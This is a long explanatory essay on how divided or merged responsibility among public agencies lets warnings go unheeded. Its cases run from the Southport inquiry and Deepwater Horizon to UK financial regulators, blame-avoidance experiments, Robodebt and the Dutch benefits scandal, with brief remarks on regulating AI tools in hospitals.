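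In Southport, many agencies received warnings, but none took charge of the danger. On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a children's dance and yoga class. The Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by Sir Adrian Fulford, found that police, schools, social workers and health services had known about his violence for years. In October 2019, he told a children's helpline that he wanted to kill another pupil, and he admitted to police that he had taken a knife to school about ten times. That December, his new school warned the police that he might "fall through the cracks" because he lived in one council area and his doctor was in another. A week later, he went back to his old school with a knife and a hockey stick, looking for the pupil he wanted to kill, and attacked a different pupil.

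Three arrangements brought agencies together, but each had a different purpose. Prevent, a government programme, tried to stop people being drawn into terrorism. Child protection dealt mainly with harm to the child, and "early help" supported families so that problems did not get worse. A boy who might kill strangers but had no clear ideology did not fit any of these purposes. Witnesses gave the inquiry no consistent answer about who had been responsible for the risk he posed. Only the youth justice service accepted part of the responsibility, and only for the year or so that a court order lasted.

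The agencies referred the boy elsewhere and closed their own files, whereas the players in Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma simply wait for one another. A referral takes little effort and looks like action, so an agency can make one and sincerely believe it has done its duty. Police officers repeatedly considered their job done once they had alerted the council's safeguarding hub, and they did not routinely hear what happened next.

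In March 2022, police found the future Southport attacker on a bus with a knife, and he told them that he had wanted to stab someone. The case fell to two probationary constables, who had the power to arrest him but knew very little about his recorded history. The Southport Inquiry concluded that officers with an adequate understanding of that history would have arrested him. They would probably then have searched his home and found the seeds he had bought to make ricin, a poison.

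Some of the information was lost within single organisations. The county council recorded that he had seriously assaulted his father in January 2021, but had lost sight of this by August. His next school received his file but did not open it until after the murders. Merging agencies would not have prevented these failures. Fulford recommended that a single agency or structure coordinate such cases, but left open whether this should be an existing agency as lead, an expanded joint arrangement or a new body. He also wanted agencies to share a method of assessing risk, and to change their culture so that they managed risks instead of referring them on. The UK government accepted in Parliament that information had been poorly recorded and shared.

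### What inquiries can and cannot establish

Inquiries are good at establishing how a failure happened. Moore-Bick and colleagues heard evidence and statements on 312 days. They warned 247 people and organisations of possible criticism, and changed some provisional conclusions after reading the replies. The inquiry into Covid-19 disclosed more than 18,000 documents to the parties for its first set of hearings. Inquiry findings are strong evidence that the cladding results went unpublished and that nobody led on the risk in Southport. They are less reliable about motives, since several Grenfell witnesses could not remember what they had thought or discussed twenty years earlier.

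It is harder to establish whether a different structure would have prevented the harm. The Southport Inquiry thought it highly likely that the attack would not have happened if there had been "appropriate arrangements and reasonable resources" from December 2019. Because this finding assumes changes to both structure and resources, it cannot show how much a lead agency would have achieved without more staff. The inquiry separately found that the attack would not have happened if the boy's parents had reported what they knew in the final week. Moore-Bick and colleagues found no single cause of the Grenfell fire, and they described dishonesty by manufacturers as well as failures by public bodies.

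Inquiries also examine only failures, which makes them a poor guide to how often divided responsibility fails. Suppose 900 of 1,000 public duties belong to several bodies and 100 belong to one. If every duty has a 2% chance of ending in disaster, there will be about 18 disasters under shared responsibility and two under a single body. Someone who read all 20 inquiry reports might conclude that sharing was dangerous, although it made no difference to the risk. Even if sharing halved the risk, shared duties would still account for about nine of the 11 disasters. Nobody knows the true proportion of shared duties, but shared mandates are common, at least in American federal law. Disasters have also happened under single regulators.

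Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The 9/11 Commission acknowledged this about its own work, noting that knowing what happened makes everything else harder to see. Judging how far the Southport boy's record stood out in 2019 would require comparing it with the records of violent teenagers who never killed anyone. The Grenfell evidence is less vulnerable to this objection because Colwell was shocked by the test at the time, though her colleague Smith did not remember it as particularly notable.

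Inquiries occasionally hear from people who think a complicated system worked. Denis McMahon, a senior civil servant in Northern Ireland, told Hallett that emergency planning there had worked well overall because, in a small place, he could get everybody into one room. Michael McBride, the chief medical officer, argued that people inside the system knew how its parts fitted together. Hallett still preferred a simpler structure because it would be easier to find out who was responsible for the work. That is a good reason if the aim is to hold someone to account. But it does not show that complexity made preparation worse, and Northern Ireland had also been without ministers from January 2017 to January 2020, which left officials unable to start major new policies.

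A better comparison would start with a random sample of serious warnings received by councils, regulators and police forces, instead of with disasters. The sample would include warnings that were not followed by harm. Researchers would record how many bodies shared responsibility for each warning and whether the law named a lead agency. Other researchers, who did not know how the case had ended, would judge whether anyone had investigated in time. The analysis would have to adjust for difficulty and funding, because governments may give the hardest problems to the largest number of agencies. It should also count false alarms, because an agency could avoid missing any danger by treating every warning as genuine.

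Such a study would need far more cases than inquiries can supply. If single bodies neglected 10% of serious warnings and groups of bodies neglected 15%, researchers would need about 680 warnings handled by single bodies and 680 handled by groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Studying reorganisations would provide stronger evidence about causes, as it did when the United States introduced alternating bank examinations. For example, if regions gave child-safety cases to a lead agency at different dates, researchers could compare regions that had already changed with those still waiting.

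The single construction regulator will be harder to evaluate, because it will replace the old arrangements everywhere in England at about the same time. Scotland, which has its own building standards system, could serve as a rough comparison. Before the new regulator opens, researchers would also need to start collecting records of how the present bodies handle warnings about unsafe products.

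## Failures under single and merged authorities

A single regulator removes the handovers between agencies where warnings get lost, but its own staff may still fail to act on a warning. Several well-documented failures happened when one body had the main responsibility for the danger, and governments often responded by splitting that body up.

### The agency that leased the seabed and inspected the rigs

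On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the well for almost three months. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, oversaw drilling safety. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their revenue.

The presidential commission on the spill wrote that "from birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Bob Graham, its co-chairman, said that revenue had consistently taken priority over safety, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The commission also found that the agency's funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. The radio station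 KUNC (2011) quoted Graham as saying that the department lacked the expertise to enforce its rules. Even a regulator with only one goal would have had trouble enforcing its rules if it could not afford engineers.

The conflict was also less direct than the phrase "revenue trumped safety" suggests. The staff who collected royalties worked mainly in Colorado, in a separate division from the inspectors on the Gulf coast, but the inspectors' division also leased the seabed. Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail* compares the MMS with the Federal Reserve and Japan's nuclear safety agency, which also had competing duties. The Cato Institute's review of the book emphasises how much political pressure affects such agencies' performance.

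The government created the MMS in 1982 as a reform, because royalty collection had been "buried" in the US Geological Survey, according to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, from a group that monitors government misconduct. After the spill, the Interior Department split the MMS into three bodies, one each for revenue, leasing and safety. The commission's co-chairmen thought the first version of this split was too weak, because the divisions still reported to the same senior official.

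In July 2026, the Interior Secretary reversed part of the split. *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* recombines leasing with safety but keeps revenue separate. The department complained of duplicate executives and computer systems, and of the work of coordinating two bureaus. It also argued that the disaster was caused mainly by companies' operational failures, not by how the MMS was organised. The commission had also blamed companies, but it did not excuse the regulator.

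The environmental group NRDC warned in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that the merger would reverse a reform meant to remove a dangerous conflict of interest. Leading Democrats asked Congress's auditors to investigate, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office. The new agency has nine months to settle its structure and a year to report on its safety inspections, so it is too early to judge the results.

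Britain separated the promotion of oil production from safety regulation more firmly after fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in July 1988. The Department of Energy promoted North Sea oil production and inspected the platforms. One of its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha the month before. Lord Cullen's inquiry reported in 1990 that the department's inspections were too superficial to test how well the operator managed safety. He recommended moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no role in promoting oil. He also wanted each operator to submit a "safety case", a document showing that it had identified the major hazards and controlled them.

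The government made both changes, so any later improvement in safety cannot be credited to the separation alone. The separation has lasted, partly because the Health and Safety Executive is outside the energy department. In the United States, an Interior Secretary created the split by order, and a successor could undo it the same way. But separation also means that, since 2015, the British safety regulator has had to coordinate with the energy department's environmental regulator on major-accident risks offshore.

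### Why some goals lose

In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Eric Biber (2009) explained why an agency may neglect one of its duties even when its staff mean well. He drew on economic models in which a principal, such as Congress, gives an agent several tasks and rewards it according to what the principal can observe.

If work on one task makes another easier, the agency gains from doing both. If the tasks compete for the same staff or work against each other, the agency has to choose. It will tend to favour the task whose results Congress can measure, because effort there reliably earns credit. The neglected goal is therefore one that is hard to measure and gets in the way of one that is easy to measure. This can happen even if industry has not captured the agency.

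Safety is hard to measure because disasters are rare. Suppose careful inspection keeps the chance of a blowout at 1% a year, and neglect raises it to 2%. The chance of ten years without a blowout would be 90% under careful inspection and 82% under neglect. Congress could hardly tell careful inspection from neglect by the agency's safety record, but it could measure each year's oil revenue exactly.

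The obvious remedy for an agency with conflicting goals is to split it. In 1974, Congress took nuclear safety away from the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power, and gave it to a new regulator. But Biber thought splitting would help only in a limited number of cases, because many goals are tied together. If separate agencies managed logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land, another agency would have to settle their disputes, and it would have the same conflicting goals.

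Biber's alternative is to leave the decision with one agency and have another check how it treats the neglected goal. The second agency could be limited to commenting, or it could have the power to block a decision. A power to block protects the goal better but brings more delay and litigation. For AI, the easily measured goal might be approving many hospital tools quickly, and the neglected one might be preventing haemorrhages, since nobody can count the ones a regulator prevented.

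### A regulator that relied on Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners and also has a legal duty to encourage aviation, which Biber gives as another example of conflicting goals. But with the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA's dependence on the manufacturer was at least as important. The agency cannot check every part of a new aircraft itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf.

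Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

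The law named one regulator, but that regulator delegated work to representatives inside Boeing. The warning was lost between them, much as the warning about cladding was lost between the laboratory and the government department before the Grenfell fire.

In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA had already warned pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. By then the FAA had the information, power and duty to act, so it failed the timing test on its own, not because of delegation.

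Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical systems, the FAA approves the employees who act for it, and interfering with their work is illegal. In 2019, the FAA had taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue these certificates in alternate weeks. The rotation lets the FAA compare its own inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's inspectors, as with the American bank examiners who take turns.

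### Twenty-two agencies in one department

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003. One was the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had been independent and answered directly to the president. It became a small part of a department devoted mainly to preventing terrorism. The department also took some disaster preparedness work away from FEMA. In July 2005, Congress's auditors reported that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for emergency workers went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism.

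Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana the following month, flooded most of New Orleans and killed well over a thousand people. Officials had rehearsed a similar storm in 2004, in an exercise called Hurricane Pam, but a shortage of money delayed the follow-up. FEMA was slow to deliver supplies and buses. A Senate committee concluded in 2006 that FEMA had been unprepared for a catastrophe on this scale, and criticised the state, the city and the rest of the department.

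The merger probably contributed to the failure, since it moved money and staff away from natural disasters. But FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent, and it was still independent when it gained a good reputation later in the 1990s, so leadership and resources evidently mattered too. In 2006, Congress left FEMA inside the department but returned most of its preparedness work and restricted the secretary's power to take functions away from it.

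### How Britain merged and divided its financial supervisors

Britain provides a longer test because it has several times changed how it supervises finance. Until the late 1990s, ten agencies supervised the industry, and the Bank of England was responsible for banks. A group that owned a bank, an insurer and an investment firm therefore answered to several supervisors. The collapses of two banks, BCCI in 1991 and Barings in 1995, had also damaged the Bank's reputation as a supervisor. The government merged the ten agencies' work into the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which took over supervising banks in 1998.

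The merger gave each company one supervisor, but the FSA, the Bank and the Treasury shared responsibility for financial stability under an arrangement known as the tripartite system.

Northern Rock's failure tested both arrangements. The mortgage bank relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets and ran short of money when those markets froze in August 2007. On 14 September, customers began queuing to withdraw their savings, in the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. The government nationalised the bank the following February.

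The *Fifth Report* of Parliament's Treasury Committee, published in January 2008, put most of the blame on Northern Rock's directors. It also found that the FSA, which alone supervised the bank, had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty". The three authorities together, it said, had been slow to arrange support and had not planned how to announce the guarantee that eventually stopped the run.

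The FSA's own auditors found that too few people had worked on Northern Rock, managers had not reviewed the supervision properly and key meetings had gone unrecorded (*FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*). The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that the work had fallen below an acceptable standard. But he said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

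Under the shared arrangements, the three authorities had identified gaps in 2004 in their ability to handle a failing bank but had not made fixing them a priority, according to the NAO, which audits government spending. Members of Parliament had questioned all three about their cooperation agreement in February 2007, seven months before the run.

The committee wanted to keep the tripartite system, but with clear leadership and one authority holding new powers over failing banks. It preferred to give those powers to the Bank rather than the FSA, because this would preserve "creative tension" between the authorities.

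Ministers gave the Bank a legal objective for financial stability in 2009 but few means of achieving it. MPA's *Treasury calls for clearer responsibilities* reports the committee's complaint that many bodies were now responsible for stability, whereas previously nobody formally had been.

The UK's new government decided to break up the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Its paper *A new approach to financial regulation* (2010) called the FSA "monolithic" because it dealt with everything from global investment banks to the smallest financial adviser. The paper argued that checking whether a bank can survive and checking whether it treats customers fairly require different cultures, which one organisation struggles to combine. It also described an "underlap", a gap between the authorities' responsibilities that left risks to the whole financial system unaddressed. This second complaint was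 about divided responsibility, so the reform had to merge some functions while separating others.

Since 2013, a committee at the Bank of England has watched for risks to the whole financial system. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also part of the Bank, checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets. In 2012, the UK government admitted that the financial crisis had revealed no satisfactory answer to the question "who is in charge?" It planned to give the Treasury a new power to settle this in an emergency.

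| Arrangement | What it cured | What it left or brought back |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, the FSA, from 1998 | Separate supervisors for different parts of one company | Very broad goals in one body |
| FSA, Bank and Treasury sharing stability, until 2013 | The Bank's combination of bank supervision with monetary policy | No clear leader, and no one watching the whole system |
| PRA, FCA and a stability committee, since 2013 | The missing duty for the whole system, and the mixture of soundness and customer protection | Two supervisors for banks and insurers, with duplicated demands |

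The new structure has not prevented gaps. London Capital & Finance, a firm that the FCA had authorised, sold risky bonds to about 11,600 people and collapsed in 2019. The former judge Elizabeth Gloster found in 2020 that the FCA had not supervised the firm effectively. Although the FCA was dedicated to customer protection, it interpreted its mandate too narrowly. Staff concentrated on the small part of the firm's business that they regulated and paid too little attention to the bonds, which were mostly outside the rules.

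Duplication has returned as well. A House of Lords committee found overlap between regulators and a disproportionate burden on companies, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). Ministers now plan another merger, which would close the Payment Systems Regulator and move its work mainly to the FCA. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Leave MoU Unchanged as Planned PSR Consolidation Awaits Primary Legislation* (2026) reported in November that the payments regulator would keep its powers until Parliament changed the law. Until then, four authorities coordinate through a written agreement, as the tripartite authorities did.

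The United States suffered in the same crisis as Britain despite having many financial supervisors, and Ireland, which had a single supervisor, also suffered badly. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Britain's single supervisor caused its banking crisis.

### Comparing countries with one supervisor and many

Case histories cannot show whether single supervisors do better on average. Čihák and Podpiera made the first systematic cross-country comparison in *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (2006). They counted a supervisor as integrated if it checked the soundness of banks, insurers and securities firms.

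They measured quality using assessments by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank of how well countries complied with international standards for supervision. For banking, they had assessments of 65 countries, mostly from 2000 to 2002, of which 12 had integrated supervisors. They added up the grades to give each country a score between 30 and 120.

Countries with integrated supervisors scored about 14 points higher. The advantage fell to 8 points when the researchers allowed for each country's general quality of regulation. Allowing for income per person instead reduced it to about 5 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Rich countries tend to supervise banks better and were also more likely to have merged their supervisors.

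A smaller sample of 36 countries had assessments for all three industries. Čihák and Podpiera divided each set of standards into four parts, such as the supervisor's independence and its enforcement practices. After adjusting for income, they found that integrated supervisors did no better on any part of banking, but significantly better on two parts of insurance and two of securities. Three of these four results met only a lenient test, which chance alone would pass one time in ten. With twelve comparisons, one such result would be unsurprising.

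Integrated supervisors were also more consistent across the three industries, most clearly in day-to-day practices such as inspection and enforcement. This supports the claim that a merger can produce a more uniform standard, which the American bank examiners failed to achieve even under shared rules. But mergers did not clearly reduce the need for staff. Supervisory staff grew by 16% between 1996 and 2003 in the 14 countries that merged their agencies from 1998 to 2002, compared with 23% on average across all 61 countries with data, but the difference was not statistically significant.

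Compliance with standards is weak evidence that supervision prevents failures. The researchers listed Britain among the countries with a single supervisor, and Northern Rock collapsed the year after they published. They acknowledged that systemic banking crises did not seem rarer in countries with integrated supervisors. They also warned against treating their results as causal, since good supervisors may be more likely to merge.

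Merging agencies also has costs that can be absent from a comparison of established ones. Čihák and Podpiera cite a review of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which found that creating the agency in 1998 drove out experienced staff and temporarily lowered the quality of supervision. The insurer HIH collapsed in 2001, although the researchers did not think the merger was a major cause.

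Research on the 2007–2009 crisis has looked more directly at stability. Melecky and Podpiera (2015), in *Placing Bank Supervision in the Central Bank*, studied whether countries were more stable when their central bank also supervised banks. They found an advantage for countries with large or rapidly growing financial markets. This fits Britain's decision to return bank supervision to the Bank of England, but it is little evidence about combining supervision across industries. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank review, identifies better information flow as a main theoretical benefit of combining supervision with monetary policy.

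### When a merger makes responsibility clearer

A merger makes responsibility clearer if the law specifies how the new body must handle conflicts between its goals. Čihák and Podpiera accept that a single supervisor can end "blame games" between agencies, but only if its objectives are well defined. Otherwise, it can defend almost any decision by pointing to a different goal. An AI regulator that had to both encourage adoption and protect patients could excuse a slow approval as caution and a dangerous one as support for innovation. Parliament could prevent this by ranking safety first and requiring the regulator to explain any exception publicly.

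An agency that takes on responsibility for AI harms must also be given the powers to act on them. Merging Britain's medicines regulator with its hospital inspectorate, for example, would not by itself let the new body take offline a chatbot that is not a medical device.

Goals that are hard to measure need protection after a merger. A separate budget for safety, or a head of safety who could report directly to Parliament, would make it harder for managers to move inspectors to other work. The merged regulator also needs enough technical staff to test companies' claims. Otherwise, it would be accountable for decisions that the developer had in effect made. This is one reason the staffing of the EU's AI Office matters.

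Finally, someone outside a merged regulator has to question it, especially because no rival agency is left to expose its mistakes. In June 2026, a group of peers objected that the government's financial services bill would end the House of Lords' oversight of the financial regulators (Norman, 2026, *Peers round on Labour for ‘eliminating’ financial watchdog oversight*). The bill has since moved to the Commons (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)). The Treasury Committee there could still question the regulators, as it did after Northern Rock. But its February 2007 hearing on the tripartite agreement did not get the gaps closed in time, so a committee also needs to follow up on the weaknesses that regulators admit to.

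## How blame is shifted after a failure

After a failure, the committees and inquiries that question regulators depend on evidence from people who want to avoid blame. In *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood (2011) sorted the ways of avoiding blame into three groups. Presentational strategies try to influence how the public sees the failure, for example by disputing the facts or keeping quiet until the press loses interest. Agency strategies formally assign a task to someone else before it goes wrong. Policy strategies replace judgement with fixed rules, or move risks on to the public, so that no official has a decision to defend.

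Sharing a duty makes the first kind easier, because nobody has to lie. After the haemorrhage in the hospital case, the medicines regulator could truthfully say that nobody had registered the chatbot as a medical device, and the hospital inspectorate that it does not assess products. Keeping quiet is also safer when several agencies are involved, since the first to comment will probably get all the follow-up questions.

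Agency strategies start before anything has gone wrong, which makes them hard to distinguish from ordinary law-making. A minister who gives ten regulators a share of AI oversight may want to use their expertise or to spread the blame. Naming a lead agency may also be defensive, because it gives the minister someone to blame. One sign of a defensive arrangement is that the body with the duty lacks the money or powers to carry it out.

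Policy strategies suit organisations that depend on each other's paperwork. If the hospital's rule is to accept any chatbot with a valid certificate, the manager who accepted this one followed the rule. The certifier checked only what its own rules required. Automation can make blame even harder to assign, because no employee may have made a decision in the individual case.

Hood argued that blaming can help to pin down responsibility. When two agencies accuse each other in public, a parliamentary committee may learn things that neither would have volunteered. Officials also seem to change tactics under pressure. In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues studied two failures of school-leaving exams, in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002. They expected officeholders to deny the problem first, then admit it while denying responsibility, and accept responsibility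 only as a last resort. Officeholders did not follow this sequence exactly, but their behaviour was consistent with the general idea that they try to avoid blame.

### Experiments on who gets the blame

An agency strategy works only if the public accepts it. *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) tested one on 1,000 people in England. Everyone saw photographs of badly damaged streets in an imaginary town and learned that its elected politicians funded street maintenance. The researchers then randomly assigned people to four groups of 250 and told each group something different about who managed the work. Finally, everyone rated the politicians' blame from 0 to 100.

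| What people read about day-to-day management | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.4 |
| A unit inside the local government manages it | 76.4 |
| A private company manages it under contract | 77.9 |
| The politicians manage it | 80.6 |

Describing the politicians as hands-on managers raised blame by 5.2 points compared with saying nothing about the arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.8). Blame was 4.2 points lower when an internal unit managed the work than when the politicians did (0.5 to 7.8), a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Delegation spared the politicians the extra blame for being hands-on, but it did not reduce blame below the level they received when people knew nothing about the arrangements.

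Compared with having politicians manage the work, the private contract made no statistically significant difference to blame, but the sample was too small to rule one out. The results are compatible with anything from a six-point fall to a one-point rise. Walker, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* and found that contracting out did reduce blame. The effects were typically weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea than in the Western setting. Marvel and Girth (2015) tested whether politicians also escape blame when more links separate them from the organisation providing a service, and found mixed support.

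These experiments measured only blame of politicians, so they don't show whether people shifted blame to the managers of the street unit or assigned less blame overall. The second result would be closer to accountability diffusion, since in the first someone is still held accountable. A laboratory game by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) addresses this question more directly. One player could divide money fairly, divide it unfairly or pass the choice to a second player. When the second player chose the unfair division, the people who lost out mostly punished that player rather than the one who had delegated.

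English local government is also an easy case, since only one council is responsible for each local street. Hurricane Katrina in 2005, by contrast, involved a city, a state and the federal government. In May 2006, the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked 397 American adults to rank seven officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and damage in New Orleans, according to START (2006), a research consortium on terrorism. Respondents saw the officials' party affiliations, their job titles or both.

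Party labels led people to blame officials from the other party. Job titles made their judgements more principled, because people could consider what each official was supposed to do. Malhotra (2008), in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, also found that Republicans and Democrats changed their views in the same direction when they learned the officials' job titles. This somewhat supports naming a responsible body in advance. But a job title doesn't describe an office's powers, so people may still blame an agency that was unable to act.

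After Hurricane Katrina, politicians tried to influence whom the public blamed for the poor response. Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues (2008) found in *Shifting the Blame* that national politicians succeeded in framing it as the state government's fault, although the effect depended on what people already believed. According to Boin, 't Hart and colleagues (2010) in *Blame Management*, President George W. Bush still received most of the blame and made matters worse by trying to deflect it. These findings are compatible because a politician can persuade some people and still look evasive to the rest.

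Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people are blamed less when a machine makes or shapes a decision. In a laboratory experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl (*Hiding Behind Machines*, 2022), people escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy (*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, 2024) asked three representative American samples about judges who followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. Overall, the advice did not change how much people blamed the judge, and it had no more effect than advice from other sources.

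The results may differ because the judges still made the final decision, whereas the laboratory participants had handed theirs over. A third experiment, by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), concerned cars that a person and a computer drive together. When both made a mistake, people blamed the human driver more. An official who approves an AI system's recommendations might therefore take blame that belongs partly to the developer, while an official who lets the system decide alone might avoid some blame.

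Experiments can also test whether people behave better when they know they will have to explain themselves. Marija Aleksovska, Thomas Schillemans and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) reviewed five decades of this research, most of it from outside public administration. Being accountable changes how people make decisions, but not always for the better. An earlier review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) found that people think most carefully when they learn beforehand that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People who already know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who learn of the audience only after deciding tend to defend their decision.

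An inquiry therefore gives people little incentive to be careful if nobody expected it. However, most of these experiments test one person answering to one audience, and they provide little evidence about how an agency behaves when it expects another agency to do the explaining.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments from several hundred thousand people. Two departments shared responsibility for it. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and collected debts, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and legislation.

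Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered a whole year. When the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the system divided the annual income equally between 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system would then calculate a debt for months in which the person had earned nothing.

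Several people warned the departments that this was unlawful.

| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | DSS's own lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law | The scheme went ahead without new legislation |
| 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled against debts based on averaging | DHS did not appeal, and the rulings stayed unpublished |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm gave DSS a draft advice that averaging was unlawful | DSS left the advice in draft |
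| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same view | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that both departments had known about the first warning. In early 2015, DHS told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan might need a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled by not asking why the advice had changed, a finding he rejected.

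The division between the departments gave each a partial excuse, because DHS could treat the law as DSS's responsibility and DSS could treat the system's operation as DHS's. But this division does not explain why the scheme continued. Officials in both departments knew enough to stop it or to ask for a definitive legal opinion, and when they did ask, the Solicitor-General settled the matter within months. As with the Grenfell cladding tests, the information had reached people with a duty to act on it.

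The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, was the most likely to catch the problem. He began an investigation in January 2017, after newspapers reported on the scheme. DSS quickly obtained new internal advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The departments also told the ombudsman that the scheme had changed since the 2014 advice, although the method the lawyers had objected to was still in use. Holmes concluded that the departments had misled him.

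In an April 2017 report, the ombudsman criticised how DHS communicated with people but did not decide whether averaging was lawful. The ombudsman accepted that the debts were accurate "based on the information available to DHS at the time". Ministers and officials then cited the report to defend the scheme, which ran for over two more years. An accountability forum that gets its facts from the people it is investigating can therefore make matters worse, because its approval helps them more than their own assurances do.

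Robodebt involved all three of Hood's strategies. The departments managed what the ombudsman heard, and each could point to the other's responsibilities. The scheme worked as a policy strategy because it applied a formula, so no official had to look at a person's circumstances and decide that the debt was real. People were left to disprove the result, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

Holmes could not punish anyone. In a confidential chapter, she named people for possible civil or criminal action, and she sent parts of the chapter to several bodies, including the federal police, the public service commissioner and the new National Anti-Corruption Commission.

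In September 2024, the public service commissioner announced that twelve current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Two of them were former heads of DHS. One had resigned from a later defence post in July 2023, after the government suspended her without pay. Officials still in government jobs received penalties such as fines and demotions, but the code provides no penalty for people who have left.

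The anti-corruption commission received six referrals and decided in June 2024 not to investigate them, partly because it expected to find little new evidence. The inspector who oversees the commission found that its head had stayed too involved in the decision despite a conflict of interest. An independent former judge then reconsidered the decision, and in February 2025 the commission said it would investigate all six.

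Robodebt only partly passes the consequences test. Some officials answered for their conduct, but nearly ten years after the first legal advice, and the penalties were light compared with the harm. Several bodies shared responsibility for imposing consequences. Victims received court-approved refunds and compensation through a separate process, funded by taxpayers.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

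The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay years of childcare benefits, often because of small mistakes. It also used a risk-scoring model that considered whether applicants had Dutch nationality. Responsibility was divided much as in Australia. The social affairs ministry was responsible for the childcare benefit law, and the tax authority, part of the finance ministry, applied it. The highest administrative court accepted a harsh reading of the law until 2019. In 2017, a lawyer inside the tax authority warned that it was acting wrongly, but her managers did not act on her advice.

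A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that officials, ministers, judges and parliament itself had all contributed to the failure. The whole cabinet resigned the next month. The resignation appears to be a heavier consequence than any in Australia, though an election was due in March anyway, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won it and stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it millions of euros, a payment from one part of the state to another. The resignation is an example of the collective blame that Thompson distrusted, because a cabinet can accept responsibility together without any member explaining a particular decision.

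### Whether inquiries make anyone answer

British inquiries, like the Australian commission, have to leave any consequences to others. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) state that an inquiry cannot determine civil or criminal liability, award damages or decide sanctions.

An inquiry influences what happens next mainly through its recommendations, which governments can accept without carrying out. In 2013, a coroner investigating six deaths in a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, urged the government to clarify its fire safety guidance. The government had not published the new guidance when Grenfell Tower burned four years later.

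A House of Lords committee concluded in *Public inquiries: Enhancing public trust* (2024) that governments too often failed to implement inquiry recommendations they had accepted, and that nobody was properly responsible for checking. It proposed a permanent committee of both Houses of Parliament to monitor implementation. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found in 2017 that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries held since 1990.

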